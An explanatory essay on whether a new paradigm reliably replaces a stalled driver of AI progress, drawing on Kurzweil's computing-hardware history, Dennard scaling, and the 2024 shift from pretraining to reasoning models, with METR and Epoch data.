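# The expectation that a new paradigm will replace a stalled driver of AI progress

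## What the expectation says, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence has improved for more than a decade because developers could keep adding computing power, training text and new training methods. None of these can expand forever. Many forecasters still expect AI as a whole to keep improving at about its present pace, because they expect a new source of progress to take over whenever an old one weakens. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about computing hardware.

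The expectation matters most to a forecaster who sees a known source of progress weakening and no replacement in sight. She must decide whether to assume that progress will slow, because nobody can name what would sustain it, or that something will turn up, because something did before. In November 2026, informed people disagreed even about whether the known source was weakening. On 10 November, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the views of a 12-person expert panel. According to the summary in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data is running short of new, high-quality data, and computing power for the leading models costs too much. Twelve days later, OpenAI released figures on its own models in which the oldest part of that practice appeared to be speeding up.

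### Three ways to spend computing power

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a small example. Show the model the words "I really like", where the true next word is "chocolate", and look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

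loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 25% scores 1.39 on that word; at 50% it scores 0.69. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token therefore rose from about 37% to about 40%. Although the gain looks small, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 could productively use step-by-step reasoning, which made the next method possible.

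*Reasoning training* takes a pretrained model and applies reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. For example, the model might write fifty long attempts at an algebra problem and receive a reward for each one that ends in the right number. The kinds of steps that led there then become more likely in later attempts. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it, so reasoning training depends on pretraining.

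*Inference scaling* means using more computation each time the finished model answers. A model that has to multiply two long numbers immediately may get the wrong product, but it is more likely to be right if it can write several hundred words of working first. This extra computation adds to the cost of every question. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens on one set of tests. At the list price of $50 per million tokens, the output alone would cost roughly $2,700.

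### The 50% time horizon and the S-curve

Log-perplexity measures progress from pretraining only. To measure progress from all sources together, forecasters often use the *50% time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

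A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has roughly even odds of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's time, and the model is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The odds also vary from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

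*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Those figures apply to the kinds of task METR chose. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

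An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a limit. Suppose the share of households in a town that own a new appliance runs, year by year, 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91%. The first five figures roughly double each year and show no sign of a limit. METR makes this point about its own data, noting that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential and that small differences in the early readings can lead to very different projected limits. Exponential growth so far is therefore poor evidence that no limit exists, and equally poor evidence of where a limit lies.

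### Drivers, and how they stall

A *scaling driver* is an input or method that predictably raises AI capability for a time as it is scaled up. Pretraining compute is the standard example. The *overall trend* is the best performance reached by each date, whichever driver produced it. A driver *stalls* when its contribution to progress falls sharply, which can happen for quite different reasons.

Returns may shrink, so that each further unit of input buys less than the last. If a tenfold increase in computing power used to remove a fifth of a model's errors and now removes a twentieth, the driver is stalling even though spending on it still grows. (Some took the launch of the larger GPT-4.5 as a case, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", as Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reported.)

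A driver may also stall because its input stops growing, even though each unit works as well as before. The AI100 panel's worry about data is of this kind, and so is its worry about cost if developers can no longer pay for a larger run.

Or the money may move to something better. If a laboratory finds that spending another $10 million raises a test score by one point when it goes to pretraining and by five points when it goes to reasoning training, it will spend the money on reasoning training. Pretraining's contribution then falls, and a chart of pretraining alone goes flat, although nothing has gone wrong with pretraining.

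When a driver stalls because of shrinking returns or a fixed input, the overall trend bends downwards unless a new driver appears. When it stalls because money has moved elsewhere, a better driver has already appeared and caused the stall, and if the new driver disappoints, the laboratory can move its money back. Historical cases in which a new driver drew money away from a healthy one are therefore evidence that people invent new drivers, but much weaker evidence that they do so when old ones fail. Real cases are often mixed, because money leaves sooner when returns are already shrinking. Separating the causes requires an estimate of what the old driver would have delivered had the money stayed.

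That estimate is hard to make, as OpenAI's pretraining figures illustrate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who saw only the earlier scores might well have concluded that returns were shrinking. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the later acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, which suggests that the driver could still produce substantial progress. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only 13 models from one company, which scored them on text from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi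 doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artifact but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that it may be.

A *successor* is a new driver that takes over after an old one stalls, or shortly before. Renewed progress in pretraining would not count, because pretraining is the old driver. The *gap* is the time from when one driver stalls to when its successor restores the earlier rate of progress.

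### Weak, middle and strong forms

People who say that "something will replace it" may mean any of three claims. The *weak form* is that a successor will eventually arrive. The *middle form* is that it will arrive within a stated number of years. The *strong form* is that it will arrive soon enough, and be powerful enough, for the overall trend to continue unbroken. The AI100 panel has doubts about scaling, but Constantin reports that it thinks further progress will come from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning. This view is close to the weak form and leaves the pace open.

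A hypothetical trend shows how much the claims differ. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour in year 0, and that horizon doubles every year. It would reach 32 hours in year 5 and 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, in year 10. Now suppose the only driver of this growth stalls completely in year 5. In one scenario, nothing replaces it for ten years, and then a successor restores annual doubling. In another, a successor takes over immediately, but the horizon then takes two years to double.

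| Year | No stall | Successor after ten years, same speed | Successor at once, half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 5 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 32 hours | 181 hours |
| 15 | 32,768 hours | 32 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 hours | 1,024 hours | 5,793 hours |

With the ten-year gap, the weak form is true, because a successor arrived, and it was as good as the old driver. But AI can't do the half-year task until year 20 instead of year 10, so anyone who relied on the strong form is wrong by a decade. The middle form is true if it says "within fifteen years" and false if it says "within five".

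The slower successor arrives on time but still reaches the half-year task five years late, and the delay keeps growing for harder tasks. By the definition above, its gap never closes, because progress never returns to the earlier rate. It therefore doesn't satisfy the strong form, which requires a successor to restore that rate as well as arrive promptly.

If the old driver stops completely and a successor restores the old rate after a gap of g years, every later milestone comes g years late. If the old driver still delivers a fraction f of its former rate during the gap, the delay is g × (1 − f), so a ten-year gap at half the old rate delays later milestones by five years. To return progress to its earlier trend, the successor would have to be faster than the driver it replaced, and even then progress would stay below the trend for a while.

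### What "paradigm" means

Forecasters usually state the expectation in terms of a "new paradigm", a term whose history can mislead. Thomas Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made "paradigm" famous. Kuhn used it narrowly for an exemplar, a model piece of research that later scientists imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. He also used it broadly for all the theories, values, instruments and assumptions that a scientific community shares, which he later called a "disciplinary matrix". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a crisis begins in his account when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can solve its most troubling puzzles, and a revolution follows if a rival supersedes it. Kuhn's account gives no timescale for this. Kuhn also held that theories from different paradigms have no common measure, but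 the strong form of the expectation needs one to draw a single trend across successive drivers.

Researchers who study technology use "paradigm" in their own sense, which goes back to the economist Giovanni Dosi, who carried the idea over from science to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Cimoli and Dosi (1994), in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development*, describe a technological paradigm as a body of problem-solving knowledge, much of it tacit, together with a shared view of how to improve things and a basic model of the product. Aircraft engineers, for example, improve the basic model along a few dimensions such as speed, take-off weight and range. The regular path of improvement within one paradigm is called a "trajectory". Cimoli and Dosi expect such regularities to hold under varying market conditions and associate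 their disruption with radical changes in the underlying knowledge. The regularities they describe therefore belong to a single paradigm, whereas the strong form of the expectation asserts a regularity that continues from one paradigm to the next, so using their vocabulary does not support it.

People discussing AI use "paradigm" much more loosely. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists landmark discoveries that led to present systems, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, the network design behind today's language models, to chatbots in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. The last two are new ways of training and using transformers. Others use "new paradigm" to mean a different kind of system altogether. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical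 AI*, describes researchers who have left language models for "world models", which learn how objects and spaces behave. One of them, Louis Castricato, gave up his doctoral studies after concluding that fundamental research on language models was essentially over.

How often new paradigms arrive depends on which of these one counts. On Alexander's list, something new has appeared every few years since 2010, but the last change as large as the transformer was nine years ago. The frequency of small changes doesn't justify the same confidence that a large one will arrive. "Successor" is a safer term than "new paradigm", provided the forecaster also states how large a change she means.

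### What believers and doubters claim

Believers claim that when a driver stalls, money and talent move to ideas that laboratories had little reason to pursue while it worked, and that one of those ideas will succeed. The more confident, including Alexander, expect a few months of confusion before progress resumes from where it left off. They would forecast AI by extending the overall trend, without needing to know what will sustain it.

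Doubters argue that past replacements don't guarantee another, since the next one may depend on a discovery that nobody can schedule. They would forecast AI progress from the drivers already known, and expect it to slow as those weaken. Some also argue that language models can never reach human-level intelligence and that a large change is still needed, so it is probably a long way off.

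## Kurzweil's version and the history of computing hardware

Computing hardware offers the longest record for checking the claim that replacements arrive reliably. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) drew a general law from that record and used it to make forecasts for specific dates, several of which have passed.

### The argument in three steps

Kurzweil defines a paradigm as any method or approach to solving a problem. He argues that a paradigm gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and that a fundamental change of approach then lets the growth continue. His main example is Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip, which engineers achieved largely by making them smaller. Kurzweil accepts that Moore's law is an S-curve and must flatten. He claims that computing as a whole won't flatten with it, because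 another S-curve will take over.

The middle step needs the most support, since a method can stop producing gains before anyone has a better one. Kurzweil supports it by arguing that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers, and that success attracts money for further work. He also considers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new habitat and multiply until food runs short. He answers that technology's growth draws on its own accumulated tools and on human ingenuity, and that the limits of matter and energy won't constrain it this century.

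His mathematical model appears most clearly in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially. This gives dW/dt = c₂NV, so the growth rate itself keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth.

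The constant c₁ sets how much computing power each unit of knowledge yields. It stays the same whether engineers are halfway through a successful paradigm or have just exhausted one, and nothing in the equations represents the search for a replacement. This amounts to assuming that gaps between paradigms are negligible, which can be checked only against the historical record.

### What the 49 machines show

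Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars. He sorted them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Five paradigms make four replacements. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this curve to the data:

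log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For ordinary exponential growth, the right-hand side would rise by the same amount every year. Here it rises by more each year, so the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. By 2023 it should have been eleven months.

The economist William Nordhaus's own estimates roughly match this curve after 1940 but contradict it before then. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus found that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. That compounds to a gain of about 400 billion times, which is close to the 70 billion or so on Kurzweil's curve given so large a range. But for the whole century before the Second World War, Nordhaus found an improvement of perhaps ten times, while Kurzweil's curve shows a gain of about 6,000 times between 1900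 and 1940 alone.

Nordhaus's figures appear to show early computing performance barely improving for a long time and then jumping. For much of the slow period, a better design already existed. Nordhaus recounts in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that Charles Babbage sketched a programmable digital computer in the nineteenth century, but nobody built it in his lifetime. A forecaster of that period who knew of Babbage's design would have been right to expect a successor, but might have waited a hundred years for it.

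The dates of the later replacements also weaken the claim that exhaustion of the old technology brings on the new one. In a printed discussion, *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that engineers had shrunk vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and that "at that point, transistors came along". But Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, when electronic computers were only a few years old. Kurzweil himself dates integrated circuits to around 1958, when computers made from separate transistors were still new. In both cases money moved to a better method before the old one had failed, so neither shows that exhaustion produces a replacement.

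### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that the widely cited regular doubling had never happened. He was mainly criticizing Moore's law and its popular versions, but his objections also apply to Kurzweil's data.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. Ten years later he looked at the most complex chips anyone could make and split the growth in their component count into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold gain. Moore attributed the remaining gain, about 100-fold, to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts. He thought engineers had nearly used this up, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every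 two years. This driver of Moore's law stalled, and no successor brought back the yearly doubling of components.

Tuomi then checked Intel's processors. During the first decade of microprocessors, the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 chip of the 1980s, it doubled about every 33 months, and in the Pentium families of the 1990s, about every 54 months. Speed in instructions per second rose about tenfold in ten years, but for roughly three and a half years after 1982 it didn't rise at all. Tuomi connects such pauses with demand. By his account, the industry repeatedly made more computing power than its customers could use, until calculators, then the IBM PC, and later the web gave them a reason to buy it. Mollick (2006) likewise found the reputation of Moore's law hard to reconcile with its actual performance, though he noted the common view that the law is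 self-fulfilling because firms use it to set their production goals.

Tuomi's more fundamental objection was to the choice of measure. Counting instructions per second can mislead, because an instruction on one machine may handle one bit and an instruction on another a thousand. Standard test programs can also mislead, because manufacturers learned to write software that did well on the tests. Economists therefore estimate quality-adjusted prices, or what a computer of fixed quality would cost from year to year. Tuomi collected these estimates and concluded that the price of computing had not halved every 18 months.

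In his reply, Kurzweil pointed out an arithmetic error in how Tuomi calculated halving times. For a price that falls by, say, 41% a year, Tuomi had used the time a price takes to double when it rises by 41% a year. A price that falls by a fraction d each year actually halves in 12 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) months. The table applies this formula to estimates that Tuomi took from Berndt and colleagues and from Pakes, all economists who study computer prices.

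| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, personal computers, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction matters most for the late 1990s, where the figures from Berndt and colleagues now show faster improvement than the 18-month rule that Tuomi had rejected. They are still below Kurzweil's yearly doubling, and Pakes's estimate for nearly the same years is far below it. These are also prices for whole computers, including screens and disk drives, so they don't measure quite what Kurzweil measured.

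Kurzweil had already answered Tuomi's point about transistor counts in his 2001 essay. He treats Moore's law there as one of five paradigms and argues that forecasters should track speed per unit of cost, because engineers can raise it in many ways besides adding transistors. Uneven growth in Intel's transistor counts therefore barely weakens his argument.

The objection about measurement survives in part. Depending on the standard used, Nordhaus's 2007 paper puts the total improvement since manual calculation at anywhere from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times. No choice within that range makes the growth disappear, but a difference of 45 times can easily change a claim about doubling times over a decade or two. Between 1950 and 1966, for example, doubling every two years gives a gain of 256 times, and doubling every three years gives 40. A few badly measured machines could blur the distinction,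 and the sources that Kurzweil lists for the book version of his chart, in *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, mix scholarly histories with magazine articles and online timelines. (More careful work has its errors too. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 chart seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude, although that wouldn't affect his growth rates.)

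The evidence for accelerating growth is therefore weaker than the evidence for rapid growth. An independent statistical study, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, could not reject the hypothesis that doubling times had been shrinking, but that result does not confirm the hypothesis. The study also raised doubts about whether such trends could last.

### The forecasts

At the 2000 symposium Kurzweil said that at least twenty paradigms could replace Moore's law, and that it was not necessarily possible to tell which one would. He expected them to use the third dimension, since chips were flat, unlike brains, and he favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that can act as transistors. By 2001 he considered it obvious that three-dimensional computing would come next. He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistor features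 would be only a few atoms wide. This was close to the industry's own view. Kurzweil reported in *Information Technology Symposium* that the chairman of Intel had recently predicted the law would last another ten to twenty years.

Others who considered the same limit saw no replacement. Finney (2002), in a mailing list post titled *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, passed on a trade newspaper's headline that CMOS, the standard kind of silicon circuit, was nearing its end with a successor "nowhere in sight".

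Neither side foresaw how long silicon would last. CMOS was the standard technology in 2012 and 2019, and it still is. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors after 2019, but more slowly and at greater expense, so whether Moore's law ended on Kurzweil's schedule depends on which version of the law one uses. Chips did become three-dimensional to a modest extent. Manufacturers stand parts of the transistor upright, build flash memory in many layers and stack memory chips, but they do all this in silicon, with methods descended from the old ones. Researchers have built small processors from carbon nanotubes, but nobody sells computers based on them as a replacement for silicon.

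Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated this at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Per $1,000, that is nearly 400 times too slow. 8-bit arithmetic is a fairer comparison, because Kurzweil had allowed for simpler calculations suited to neural networks. The card does it about eight times faster, which is still about 50 times too slow per $1,000.

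Kurzweil argued that errors of this size hardly matter, because growth makes up for them within a few years. A 50-fold shortfall takes only about five years to close if the doubling time is eleven months, but about eleven years if the doubling time is two years. His confidence about the date rested on the acceleration, which was the least secure part of his data.

### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

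The important stall came well before 2019 and had little to do with the number of transistors. In *Less is Moore*, a column first written in April 2005, Pountain (2012) complained that every big announcement from Intel set off a new round of stories about the end of Moore's law. He admitted writing one himself in 1997. His column was a response to Intel's announcement of a Pentium with two processors, or *cores*, on one chip. Moore's law was still holding fairly well at the time, but Intel had turned to two cores because it could no longer make one core much faster.

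A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades each new generation had a faster one. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this was possible. The power a transistor uses while switching is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it has to move) times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every length to 70% of its former size, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 70%, the voltage can fall to 70% as well, and the transistors can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, as much power, so a chip of the same size can have twice as many transistors and a faster clock without running hotter.

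This pattern, known as *Dennard scaling*, depended on the falling voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage passes a threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor will switch slowly. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. Current leaks through it, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt raises the leakage roughly tenfold. In 1974 the leakage was too small to worry about. By the mid-2000s it wasted so much power that engineers could hardly lower the supply voltage any further, and the voltage stayed at around one volt.

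The table shows what one further round of shrinking does in each situation, compared with the generation before.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage stuck, faster clock | Voltage stuck, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Heat per unit of area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

Once voltage stopped falling, raising clock speeds further would have doubled the heat with each generation of chips, which were already difficult to cool, so manufacturers gave up rapid increases in clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second (3.8 gigahertz) in 2004 and at about 6 gigahertz twenty years later. According to figures that Tuomi cites, desktop clock speeds rose nearly tenfold between 1986 and 1995, a pace that would have brought a gain of around a hundredfold in twenty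 years.

Shrinking transistors still let designers fit more of them on a chip, and designers used the extra ones to add cores. Two cores can do twice the work of one if the work can be divided between them. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel, n cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n), a formula known as *Amdahl's law*. With p at 90%, sixteen cores make the program 6.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, or more than twice as fast if only half of it can run in parallel.

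Graphics processors take the same idea much further. They contain thousands of simple arithmetic units, each slower than a conventional core, that can work on different pixels at the same time because the pixels' colours don't depend much on one another. Neural networks also suit these processors, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the multiplications can run side by side. A task that is 99.9% parallel runs about 500 times faster on a thousand units than on one.

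These chips were already improving rapidly when clock speeds levelled off, so they were not a response to the stall. *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), an announcement for a Stanford conference, says that the capacity of graphics processors had been doubling faster than every 18 months for at least eight years. The page is promotional and gives no data, but its claim fits the history of the video game industry, which paid for the chips. Programmers took several more years to adapt them to general calculation. Kurzweil's list of candidates included optical, DNA and quantum computing but not graphics processors, though he did attribute the brain's power to its parallel organisation.

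Programs that can't run in parallel gained much less. In a simulation of a single molecule's motion, for example, each step needs the result of the step before, so a thousand cores can share the work within one step but can't start the next one early. Such programs continued to speed up as designers improved memory and found small pieces of work that one core could do at the same time, but far more slowly than in the 1990s.

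### Which form of the expectation the record supports

Whether hardware kept its trend thus depends on the measure. In the broadest test, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) estimated the cost of computation, allowing for new types of chip and for cloud computing. They found that the cost had continued its rapid long-run decline, which slowed only from the mid-2010s, about ten years after clock speeds stalled. By this measure, the strong form held through the end of Dennard scaling, with no visible gap.

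Kurzweil's version fits less well after the mid-2010s, when costs kept falling but more slowly than before. The slowdown also counts against the double exponential, under which the decline should have sped up. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extended Kurzweil's chart to 2016 in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), reports that computing power per dollar had doubled every year for thirty years. But his chart plots the best machine of each period, so it is a poor guide to ordinary costs, and it ends shortly after the slowdown began. Coyle and Hampton's figures stop in 2023 at the latest, so they can't show whether the huge investment in AI chips since then has restored the earlier pace.

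| Measure | After the mid-2000s | Result for the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computation | Fell at its earlier rate for about ten years, then more slowly | Strong form held for about a decade, then weakened |
| Speed of serial programs | Rose much more slowly | Strong form failed; no successor has restored the earlier rate |
| Clock speed | Rose by little more than half in twenty years | Strong form failed; no successor has restored the earlier rate |

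The middle form has the same result. A prediction that a successor would arrive within five years would have been correct for parallel arithmetic, but even a prediction of twenty years would have been wrong for serial speed. The weak form remains possible for both and always will, since a faster kind of serial processor could still be developed.

Kurzweil argued for speed per dollar in 2001, several years before clock speeds levelled off, so it would be unfair to accuse him of choosing the measure because it survived. It was among the measures then in use that held up best, but that result still depended on luck. A rich industry wanted parallel chips for games, and neural networks happened to need the same arithmetic. The rising research effort that kept Moore's law going also helped. In 2004, someone who planned to train neural networks would have done well to extend the overall trend in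 computing costs without asking what would sustain it. Someone whose simulation had to run one step at a time would have done better to examine the known drivers, see that voltage could fall no further, and plan for slower progress.

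## From pretraining to reasoning models: what one replacement shows

People who expect a new paradigm to replace a stalled one usually cite one recent case in AI, the shift from pretraining to reasoning training. The dates only loosely fit the common account, in which pretraining stopped producing gains in 2024 and reasoning training replaced it within months, so overall progress never paused.

### The order of events

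OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model with reasoning training, on 12 September 2024. Press reports of trouble with pretraining began eight weeks later. On 9 November, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) reported that employees testing OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, found that it beat the existing models by less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that it might not be reliably better at coding. Four days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had finished a first round of training Orion in September and that the model had missed the company's target. According to NDTV's reprint, Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of internal expectations, Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and developers were struggling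 to find new, high-quality text written by people.

In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, publicly confirmed the impression, saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from, as reported in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Sutskever knew the subject well, but he had also just founded a company to develop an alternative.

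OpenAI previewed o3, a stronger reasoning model, that same month. It released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April, and GPT-5, which combined quick answers with long reasoning, in August.

So o1 was public before the press reported the stall, and OpenAI had started work on it much earlier. Hu and Tong note that o1 was previously called Q* and Strawberry, and newspapers were writing about Q* in November 2023. OpenAI's managers may have seen pretraining weaken before outsiders did and sped up o1 as a result, but no public evidence shows this. As with the transistor, engineers were developing the new method before the old one had clearly failed.

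### What AI leaders concluded

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the optimistic argument in advance. In June 2024 he wrote that developers were running out of internet text and that this could soon become a serious obstacle to pretraining. He expected them to solve this because every large laboratory was betting on methods such as synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He also thought that models would improve greatly if they could work on a problem for much longer before answering. His prediction is stronger evidence than the explanations people offered afterwards, because he named roughly the right methods three months before o1-preview was released. But he had recently worked at OpenAI, which was building that model, so we can infer little from his success about how well an outsider could have done.

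Hu and Tong reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in October 2024 that "we've now discovered a second scaling law", which applies when a model answers. By January 2025 he was describing three: one for pretraining, one for the training that follows it, and one for computation when a model answers. Huang, whose company sells the chips that all three require, presents the new methods as adding to pretraining rather than replacing it.

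Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious at first. According to the Bloomberg article by Metz, Ghaffary and colleagues, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain of them. In January 2025 he wrote that what developers scale up changes from time to time, and that in 2024 the focus had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This treats a change of driver as routine, which is close to the strong form of the expectation. Sam Altman said in early November that OpenAI would concentrate on o1 and its successors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery*. A few days later he posted that there was no wall.

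Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, accepted the common account but saw a problem for regulators, who had built their rules around the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If capability could now rise without larger runs, such thresholds would miss some of the models they were meant to catch.

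### Progress on Epoch's index

The most thorough check on whether progress continued comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. For a related mathematics index, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the kind of model involved. It gives each AI system an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and then looks for the values that best fit the results:

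probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. Because the questions link the systems, Epoch can compare two systems that took different tests. On its main index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

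Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly 90% faster. The size of the speed-up is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

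The estimated date, April 2024, fits poorly with the common account because it is five months before the release of o1-preview. Even the 90% interval ends on 19 August, so taken literally, the estimate means the acceleration began before the successor arrived.

The method may explain much of this, because two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models without requiring them to meet. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 in September 2024, nearly five points above the non-reasoning line, and then rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to meet would therefore put the bend several months too early, which is roughly what happened.

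In an April 2026 report, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and tested each curve on later data. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the later data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. If one of those curves is right, progress was speeding up anyway, and no single replacement explains the acceleration.

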